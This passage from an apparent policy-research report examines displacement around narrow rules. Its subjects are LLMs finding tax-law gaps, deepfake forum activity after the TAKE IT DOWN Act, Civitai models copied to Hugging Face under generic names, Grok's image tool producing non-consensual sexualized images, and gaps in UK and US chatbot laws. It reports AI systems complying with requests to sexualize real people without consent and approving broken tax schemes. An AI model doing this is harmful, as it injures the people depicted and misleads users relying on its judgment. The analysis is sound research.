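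OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 fully working schemes out of 36, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new, since the researchers searched court decisions and tax authority documents and did not find it. Both models had considerable help because someone had already picked out the relevant passages from a very large body of tax law. More recent models would probably do better on both tests.

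Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested whether newer models could reject false gaps. They changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that the scheme could no longer work, then asked the models whether it was still legally "viable", meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable basis for trying it. The correct answer was always no. OpenAI's o3 wrongly approved 12 schemes, Gemini 2.5 approved 14 and Claude 4 approved 20. Llama 3.3, an older type of model that does not reason at length before answering, approved 31.

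Such errors matter to anyone who wants to use these models to test draft laws. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 to list every ambiguity in 20 Greek laws. It listed 312, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". Given the model's record on broken tax schemes, a lawyer would have to check each entry before treating it as a gap that someone could use.

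## Before-and-after studies: sexual deepfakes after a new law and a site closure

Records of real behavior can show how many people use a gap in a rule, which simulations cannot. Some of the best records so far are of sexual deepfakes, because people post them on public forums where researchers can count them each week. In spring 2025 the US Congress passed a law against publishing them, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sharing them, shut down. Two researchers at Princeton then measured what happened on three other forums.

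### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers and leaves out

One of the two main parts of the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. This covers both authentic images and deepfakes, which the Act calls "digital forgeries". For an image of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

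The other part requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, and the president signed it on May 19. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process.

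The Act does not make it an offense to make a deepfake and keep it, or to build or share the software. It covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image, so it excludes crude fakes. The removal duty applies to sites and apps that mainly host users' content, and exempts email, broadband providers and sites that select their own content. To prevent one way around that last exemption, Congress also covered sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business, even if they select all the images themselves.

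Some of the Act's limits are uncertain. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not define "publish", so a court could decide that sending an image to one person by direct message is not publishing it. The removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section lists digital forgeries separately, so a platform might argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. It probably does have that duty, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

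Someone who wanted to continue without breaking the Act could therefore keep the images private, trade the tools instead of the images or, if courts read "publish" narrowly, use direct messages. Displacement caused by the Act's scope should appear in those activities, but most available data come from public forums.

### Activity on three other forums

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tracked activity on forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They named only 4chan, because naming the other forums could send visitors to those sites.

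- Website A is a large forum for sexually explicit media. It has a section for fakes and deepfakes, which admits only images of adults with a certain level of fame.
- Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own posts. The relevant tags are "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".
- 4chan is an anonymous message board. In its "Adult Requests" section, users ask others to find or make sexual images. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classified 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

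To allow for growth in a whole forum, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control for each section they studied. This is a weighted mix of the same forum's other pornographic sections, with weights that make the mix follow the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The gap in any week is

gap = Y − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ)

where Y is the number of posts in the deepfake section, each X is the number in another section, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose two other sections had 1,000 and 500 posts in a week, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 (these figures are invented). The control would be 800 posts. If the deepfake section had 1,100, the gap would be 300.

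The researchers treated the House vote on April 28 and the closure of MrDeepfakes on May 5 as a single event, leaving 23 weeks of data after it. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran placebo tests, treating each of the other sections in turn as the affected one and calculating how much worse its control fitted after the event than before. If the deepfake section's fit worsens the most of all 27 sections, its rank is 1 and its p-value is 1 ÷ 27, or 0.037. A low p-value means a result this extreme would be unusual among sections the event should not have affected.

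| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
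| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted in the previous two months. 4chan has no contributor figures because its users are anonymous.

The raw gaps are hard to compare because the forums differ so much in size. As a share of each section's average weekly posts over the whole period, the gap is about half on Website A, a third on 4chan and a little over a tenth for AI-tagged posts on Website B. The 4chan gap is the largest in raw numbers but has the weakest statistical support, because the test included only ten sections. The lowest p-value it could produce is 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

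The other two categories on Website B showed no statistically significant change. Posts tagged "Fakes" kept growing at about the same rate as their control, and posts tagged "Celebrities" fell somewhat below theirs.

On Website A, posts began to exceed the control in mid-March, about six weeks too early for the House vote to have started the increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, the deadline for websites to assess their illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. The average gap in posts barely changed, at 762.7 a week. But the control's squared error was 635 times as large after the start date as before it, compared with 79 times in the main analysis. A break in March therefore fits the data much better than one in late April.

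They suggest that users may have anticipated the US law or reacted to the British one, but acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. The rise began seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure cannot explain it.

### Did people move, or was the activity growing anyway?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that pressure from regulators mainly moved activity between platforms. Their data provide good evidence that deepfake activity on these forums did not fall, but weaker evidence that it moved there from elsewhere.

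The size of the increase is one reason for doubt. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, an average of roughly 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week, so if the closure had caused the whole increase, the displacement ratio would be above 5 before counting the other forums. MrDeepfakes was probably busier near the end than its average suggests, and a post there may have taken more work than a post on Website A. Still, people who moved elsewhere and posted at their old pace could hardly account for the increase. Some of it must have come from new people or from existing users who started posting more.

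Better tools are a plausible cause of that growth. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) examined 40 million images on Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models. The share the site classed as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, before the events of 2025. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that open-source tools have helped widen the range of targets on 4chan from celebrities to ordinary people.

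The synthetic control accounts for changes that affect a whole forum, such as a surge in visitors, but not for this kind of drift. A new image generator increases posts in the AI section without affecting the sections for ordinary photographs that make up the control. A better comparison would be AI-made sexual images of invented people, which are made with the same tools but fall outside the Act.

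Website B's tags suggest what that comparison might find. The "AI-generated" tag covers anything users make with AI tools, whether or not it shows a real person, while the "Fakes" tag is for images altered to look like someone else. Posts tagged "AI-generated" increased and posts tagged "Fakes" did not, as one would expect if the tools were improving and few people had arrived from MrDeepfakes. Users may also have changed how they label their posts. If they switched from the "Celebrities" tag to "AI-generated", the fall of 64.8 posts a week in "Celebrities" could account for more than half of the rise in "AI-generated".

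The 4chan data have a different problem, because the site was offline from April 14 to April 25 after an incident and returned three days before the House vote. The control sections also went offline, so the outage does not rule out a real effect. But people who wanted an image during those 11 days may have saved their requests until the site returned, while people who normally browsed other sections had no reason to catch up afterward. A backlog of requests might explain some of the increase in May, but it is unlikely to explain an increase that lasted for months.

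Finally, the researchers counted posts and contributors without tracking individuals from one site to another. Many of these people may have used several sites all along. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes users of deepfake forums who exchange tools, advice and images across several platforms at once. Someone who had posted on both MrDeepfakes and Website A before the closure would not be a new arrival on Website A, even if they posted only there afterward.

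It is also unclear how much the law contributed to the closure. MrDeepfakes announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, but nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the bill, which was not yet law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also note that by 2023, 48 states already had some kind of law against publishing intimate images without consent, although not all of those laws expressly covered deepfakes.

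### Less policed or outside the law?

Narrow scope would explain any move to these forums only if the Act did not cover them, and it mostly did. The publication offense applies to anyone who knowingly publishes such an image through an online service, whichever site they use. All three forums also appear to meet the definition of a covered platform, because they serve the public and mainly host users' content. When the data ended, the removal duty had not yet begun for the forums or for MrDeepfakes.

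Requests on 4chan are a partial exception. Asking for a deepfake is not an offense under the Act, although posting the finished image in reply can be. But people were making such requests on 4chan long before the bill, so much of that activity already took a form the Act does not cover, rather than shifting to it in response.

The forums differ mainly in how they handle complaints. Website A does not honor copyright claims or removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Website B generally complies with them and keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. 4chan explains how to request removal, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone can process a request.

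Website A gained the most for its size and Website B the least, as would be expected if people were looking for weak policing. However, three forums are too few to establish a pattern, and Website A's rise began before the vote. If people did move to places where they expected less enforcement of the same law, broader wording would have done little to stop them, though more enforcement might have.

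US authorities later showed that the Act can be used against dedicated deepfake sites with links abroad. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes the first seizure of web addresses under the Act, in June 2026. The two addresses, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, led to hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of women. Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site, and French police arrested someone in Nice. Website A's users could not have known in 2025 whether the Act would be used in this way.

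### What happened after other sites and communities closed

An earlier US case is closer to displacement caused by the limits of a law, in this case its territorial reach. In 2018, two weeks after Congress passed a pair of bills against online sex trafficking, two large sex-advertising sites closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, however, commercial sex advertisements had increased, as had visits to offshore sites beyond US jurisdiction.

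Users can get around a rule that applies in only one country even when a site promises to comply. Website B's administrators have said they will follow the UK's guidelines on checking visitors' ages, but they also encourage users to connect through a VPN, which can make a visitor appear to be in another country.

In the research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review, some bans on communities lowered both activity and toxic language on the platform that imposed them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues, for example, examined hate speech in a 2017 study after Reddit banned several communities in 2015. Other studies found that banned groups stayed active elsewhere, often in less visible places, so a fall on one platform is not necessarily a fall across the internet. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community.

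### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Forum counts cannot show whether the same people or images moved. A May 2025 ban at Civitai provides better evidence because digital files can be identified by their digital fingerprints. Civitai hosts adapters, small add-on files that let an AI image generator depict something new. Many reproduced the appearance of a specific real person, usually a woman.

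Civitai banned AI models of real people that month. It attributed the decision partly to new AI regulation in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and it was also under pressure from card payment processors. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to images, not to the models that make them. If the Act did influence Civitai, it reduced an activity outside its scope.

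Users responded by archiving the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they downloaded the models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing all kinds of AI models. Hundreds of people joined the effort on the chat service Discord, and someone wrote software to copy the models in batches. The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website matched each deleted model to its new location. The reporter entered details of the deleted models into that site and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

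This is much stronger evidence of movement than a rise in forum posts, because the same files left one site and appeared on another, and the people who moved them discussed why. The new site was also outside the rule. Civitai's ban applied only to Civitai, and although Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent, its policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) had counted more than 34,000 publicly downloadable deepfake models, most of them on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic's count in January 2025 was similar, with 33,804 adapters for real people on Civitai alone. Dividing 5,000 by 34,000 gives a rough ratio of 15%.

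Using the same Zurich researchers' data, 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models after the ban. Dividing by that figure lowers the ratio to about 10%. It is arguably the better denominator, because it counts the models the ban removed rather than those that existed some months earlier. The numerator is a minimum, since it includes only the copies a reporter could trace through one archive that users were still adding to.

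Both percentages count copies of models rather than uses of them, so neither is a displacement ratio for harm. Hawkins and colleagues found that the deepfake models in their count had almost 15 million downloads in total, or about 440 each. If each hidden copy on Hugging Face had a tenth as many, 44, over the same length of time, the copies would have 220,000 downloads, about 1.5% of the original total, even though 15% of the files had survived.

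Other facts suggest the percentages understate what remained. Volunteers probably saved the most popular models first. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it at home, where no site's policy applies, and a single model can produce any number of images. Lost models are also easy to replace. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that making an adapter takes as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

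The ban may have worked better on casual users, as the theory of switching costs predicts. Before the ban, someone curious could search Civitai for a celebrity's name, but afterwards they needed to know about a separate archive. Download figures for the copies could confirm this, but nobody has published them.

### Tests of Hugging Face a year later

In July 2026 the European research group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of Hugging Face. The audit focused on "Spaces", free demonstrations that let visitors run an AI model in a web browser. It used three methods.

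They collected the most popular Spaces and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked what users had typed or uploaded. According to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), the review covered nearly 500 Spaces, so about 15 of them had a safeguard of their own.

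They then gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a person and a short, plainly worded request to undress her, and seven complied.

The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to learn what real visitors wanted. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they logged 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about six in ten of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in an uploaded picture. Among the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a child.

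Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a lower bound for such tools, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be high because people refused by well-known services have to look elsewhere, while someone who wants to remove a background from a photograph can use any of those services. If so, the figure partly reflects displacement from stricter products. One week of data with no earlier measurement cannot show whether this happened, because the same requests would appear if people had always used Hugging Face this way. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there whose file names openly advertised pornography of female celebrities, in breach of the site's own policy. That is also evidence of weak enforcement, but it does not show where the activity came from.

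The audit suggests that technology was moving beyond what Civitai's rule covered. Recognizable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests. The Spaces edited whatever picture a visitor supplied, so nobody had to find or train a model of a particular person. A ban on "models of real people" does not obviously cover a general image editor that can undress anyone. Even if every site had adopted Civitai's policy and enforced it perfectly, some of the activity would have shifted to tools the policy did not cover.

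Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament targeted the tools more directly in June 2026. It approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to start on December 2, 2026.

### Since the removal duty began

The US removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces it, said its chairman had written to major platforms the week before to remind them. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that all the major technology platforms had set up ways to request removal, although campaigners complained that nobody could see how the companies made their decisions.

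Some of the forms were hard to find. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a small note at the bottom of Instagram's ordinary reporting screen that linked to a form outside the app.

The FTC (2026) also warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal, and that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The Act's removal duty applies to images on a company's platform but does not prohibit the tool itself, so a company could add a removal request form and keep making nude images of people for customers who save the results privately.

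Legal pressure seems to affect how quickly platforms act. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) summarizes an audit of X (formerly Twitter) from before the duty began. X removed AI-generated nudes far more quickly when researchers reported them as copyright violations than when they reported them under its own non-consensual nudity policy.

The removal duty may also have a gap, because it extends only to "known identical copies". Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* warns that generative AI can quickly produce many different images of the same person, and victims have to request the removal of each one. Someone who wants to keep harassing a victim may only need to generate a new picture. The same article calls on platforms to include removals under the Act in their transparency reports. Those figures would help show whether people are switching to new images,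 particularly if platforms recorded how often a victim had to file another request.

So far the public evidence consists mostly of enforcement steps and complaints. In September 2026, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These reports will help identify offenders, but a rise in complaints could mean either worse compliance or greater awareness of the law.

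Repeating the forum study around May 19, 2026, when the Act's removal duty takes effect, would be more informative. Website A ignores removal requests and Website B generally honors them, so the duty should make Website A relatively more attractive. If the duty shifts activity to Website A, deepfakes of real people should increase there compared with Website B. AI-made images of invented people, which the Act does not cover, should show no such difference.

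## Case reports: image tools and chatbots covered in one product but not another

Few narrow AI rules have data as good as the forum counts on sexual deepfakes. The evidence on most of them consists of case reports, in which journalists, auditors or a regulator describe how one product worked over a few weeks. These reports can establish that a gap existed and that people used it, but they can rarely show how much activity moved into it, because nobody measured the activity before the rule took effect.

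The most complete set of reports concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 the social network X, which xAI owns, restricted Grok's image tool in one place but not in others. UK online safety law had nearly the same gap.

### What X restricted, and when

People could reach Grok's image tool through X or through Grok's separate website and app. On X, anyone who tagged Grok's public account in a post got a picture back in the same public thread. X also put an "edit image" button on pictures that users had uploaded. Grok's website and app kept results private unless the user shared a link, and they were more permissive. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on the website that allowed full nudity, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

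Images posted by Grok's public account caused the scandal. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women.

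By January 9, X had responded by limiting image requests in public posts to paying subscribers. CNN found that any user could still press the edit button, and that the website and app still made images for free. On January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. TechSpot (2026) reported that X also promised to block such images on its platform in countries where they are illegal.

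| Way of reaching Grok | After the first limit | After the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging Grok in a public post on X | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with no revealing edits of real people |
| "Edit image" button on X | Open to everyone | Revealing edits blocked where they are illegal |
| Grok's own website and app | Open to everyone | Open to everyone |

The first limit covered only one channel (public posts) and one type of actor (people who had not paid). The second added a condition about content but still did not cover the website or app.

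### How well the limits worked

Later tests consistently showed that the public account changed a great deal and the private tool much less. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of the account's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that fall came before X announced the second limit, so the first limit or an unannounced filter probably caused it.

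Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot itself with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualized or humiliating versions and often said that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so ordinary safeguards can block such requests. In February the UK government nevertheless credited its own pressure with getting "the function" removed.

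The best measurement of the public account covers February 19 to March 27. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had granted a request for a sexualized image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

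The difference between the earlier 50% and the 3% does not measure the effect of the limits. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal clothing, including people who may have wanted the picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualize a real person. Fontana and colleagues also have no figures from before the limits.

Their data do show that the confirmed cases came from 839 remaining users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. Switching-cost theory predicts something like this, but the same few people may have accounted for just as large a share in December.

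Users on X may also have shifted from clothing that the second limit named to clothing that it did not. Conger and colleagues observed in late January that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. In the February and March data, 28.4% of the confirmed cases involved swapping in a particular costume, such as a bunny or maid outfit, and only 5.2% involved swimwear. Since Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok granted, the low swimwear figure may simply mean that the filter worked. Showing displacement would require evidence that people whose bikini requests failed then asked for costumes.

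By June 2026, undressing images had become noticeably rarer on X, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about tighter filters. But WIRED reporters who looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website still found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos made without consent, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the material after the reporters asked about it.

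### Did people move to the app or were they already there?

AI Forensics describes the split between X and Grok's website as "regulatory arbitrage". The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It covers X but did not cover Grok's website and app, so xAI could restrict Grok on X, where it was under scrutiny, and leave the website and app alone. This gap made displacement possible, but showing that it happened would require evidence that people switched from Grok's public account on X to the website or app because of the limits.

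At least some of the activity on Grok's website predates the first limit, so it reflects a gap that already existed rather than a shift caused by the limit. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, published on January 7, before that limit, describes a cache of about 1,200 links to creations on the site. A researcher at AI Forensics found that around 800 of them contained images or video, all archived since August 2025. Some showed real celebrities in sexual acts.

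Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics looked again on January 19 and found that an "overwhelming" majority of 2,000 user conversations with Grok depicted nudity or sexual activity. This confirms that people were using the tool after the limits were introduced, but without a similar sample from December, it is not evidence that more people were using it.

Some users probably still moved to tools the limit did not cover. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the public account's images before the first limit and nearly all of them afterwards. The users who had made the other 78% could pay, stop, use the edit button or open the free app. The last two options took almost no effort.

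The app was not a perfect substitute for public replies, which put the altered picture in front of the woman and her followers. Fontana and colleagues point out that a public reply made and spread the image in a single act, whereas older tools left the user to post the result separately. A private app was therefore less useful to someone who wanted to humiliate a woman in public, but it served someone who only wanted the picture just as well, and with fewer restrictions. Others had joined a craze that might have faded within weeks anyway.

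There is far too little evidence to separate these groups. If users had made a tenth of the 1.8 million sexualized images on the app instead, it would have produced an extra 180,000 in nine days, nearly all of them private. Such an increase would barely show in an archive of 800 shared links. xAI could answer the question by counting how many people who lost access to the public account made similar images on the website or app in the following weeks. It has published no such count, so nobody outside the company can calculate a displacement ratio.

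### The same gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, 2026. Three weeks later it explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. According to Ofcom (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act altogether if it does none of the following:

- let users interact with other users as well as with the chatbot
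- search several websites or databases to answer a question
- generate pornography

Even when a chatbot meets one of these conditions, the Act does not cover everything it produces. An image it creates without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. For pornography, the provider's main duty is to check visitors' ages, which keeps children from seeing the image but does not protect the person depicted. Katten reports that Ofcom has used the age-check duty against a standalone service by opening an investigation into the company behind the chatbot Joi.com.

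Identical pictures could therefore have different legal consequences for the company. If Grok posted one on X, Ofcom could examine whether X had done enough to stop it spreading. If Grok's app made the same picture for one user, Ofcom generally had no power over its creation. The gap applied only to companies. From February 6, 2026, anyone in the UK who created or requested such an image without consent committed a crime, whichever tool they used.

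This gap was in the Act from the start, and it was publicly known. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023 to deal mainly with social networks and search engines. According to Westminster Brief, the chair of a parliamentary committee complained in November 2025 that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) then set out the three conditions on December 18, three weeks before X's first limit. Grok's website already offered Spicy Mode by then, so Ofcom's investigation cannot have pushed that activity outside the Act.

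Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that "loophole" understates the problem. The Act requires companies to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread through their services, a duty that makes little sense for an image one person makes in private. Even when a chatbot searches the web, it is unclear whether its results count as "search results", which the Act defines as a response to a request "made by the user". Classifying every chatbot as a regulated service would not fix these mismatches.

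Privacy law had no such gap, because its scope depends on the use of personal data, not the type of service. The UK's privacy regulator opened an investigation into both X and xAI on February 3. Canada's privacy commissioner later concluded that xAI had broken the law by launching the image tool without appropriate safeguards.

### The 2026 power to close the gap

The UK government promised on February 16 to bring all chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. As a first step, it gave itself the power to do so through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law at the end of April. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) explains that the amendment lets a minister extend the Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit certain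 serious offenses. The power can apply to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content.

The power has no effect until a minister uses it. On December 8, 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to do so. It had already decided to close the gap and was consulting only about the method, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). One proposal would create a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf, according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Companies that fail to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

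The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Any rule that closes the gap will therefore come more than a year after Ofcom publicly described it. Meanwhile, Ofcom's case against X has continued under the old scope. By October 2026, Ofcom had reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

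If the new category covers only chatbots that a company runs, people could switch to models on their own computers. Extending it to hosts of downloadable models may burden a lot of harmless open-source work, and Rei-Anderson asks how Hugging Face could assess every model it hosts for the risk of illegal content. Ordinary users would also lose some privacy if the duties led companies to monitor individual conversations.

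### What counts as a companion chatbot

Several US states regulate "companion" chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend or partner, but not most other chatbots. California and New York passed the first such laws in 2025, and their definitions differ in ways that affect how the laws can be avoided.

California's SB 243 defines its scope mainly by what a system can do. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, some simple voice assistants, and video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm.

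Under New York's 2025 law, a system counts as an AI companion if its maker designed it to simulate a lasting human relationship through all three of these features: remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts customer-service bots, internal business tools, and systems that their makers design and market mainly for research, technical help or greater efficiency.

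New York's test is easier to avoid than California's because it requires all three features. A company might escape it by removing the unprompted questions and leaving the rest of a friendly chatbot unchanged, or by arguing that its product is mainly a research assistant. California's test covers chatbots capable of meeting social needs, whatever their makers intended. It may also cover general assistants that most people use for homework or recipes.

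Both states went further in 2026. A California law from September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. New York's new law bans companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes a policy analyst who warns that several of these categories are broad or undefined. Developers may be unsure where normal conversation ends and a banned feature begins.

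Companies have tried to influence where such boundaries fall. McQue's NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), reports that technology companies want rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar wording in several states' bills. In Arizona, certain duties would apply only to "an account holder who is a minor", and in Hawaii only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Safety advocates object that a company could ignore strong signs that a visitor without an account is a child. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects to the provisions for different reasons.

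There are legitimate reasons for such limits. A broad definition of "companion" can impose child-safety duties on a bot that tracks parcels. If a company is liable whenever it should have guessed a user's age, it may check everyone's age, which means collecting identity documents or face scans from adults. These reasons are much stronger for a parcel bot than for a general assistant that remembers a teenager's problems and asks about them the next day.

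If a company wins an exemption before a law passes, the law has a gap from the start. Displacement could follow if teenagers left regulated companion apps for exempt assistants. New York's ban takes effect on January 1, 2027. To measure such a shift, researchers need figures from before that date on teenagers' use of both kinds of product.

### Bans on tools made for undressing people

Some rules depend on what a product is for. The Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime in the UK to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "nudification tool". When the government announced the plan, Burton noted in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* that it was unclear whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok. If courts take the phrase to mean software made for undressing people in images, a general image editor will probably fall outside it, even if it readily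 produces such images.

The EU ban that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 deals with this more directly because it also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards. It can therefore apply to a general-purpose editor that nobody built for undressing people. Regulators and courts will have to work out what counts as "reasonable", but Reuters' test offers a starting point, since three rival chatbots refused prompts that Grok accepted.

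The difference matters because a product's declared purpose is easy to change. The owner of an undressing app can rename it a photo editor or a virtual fitting room in an afternoon. Customers who search for "nudify" will then find the app less easily, but under a pure purpose test, some owners will still find the change worthwhile. Under the EU's safeguards test, renaming the app would not help unless the owner also added safeguards.

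### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois similarly barred companies from offering or advertising therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for support tasks such as administration. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so how a company describes its app can affect whether the law applies.

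The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Earkick, a mental health app, had stopped calling its chatbot a counselor on its website and now presented it as a tool for self-care. Other apps blocked users in states with bans, which is closer to compliance than avoidance.

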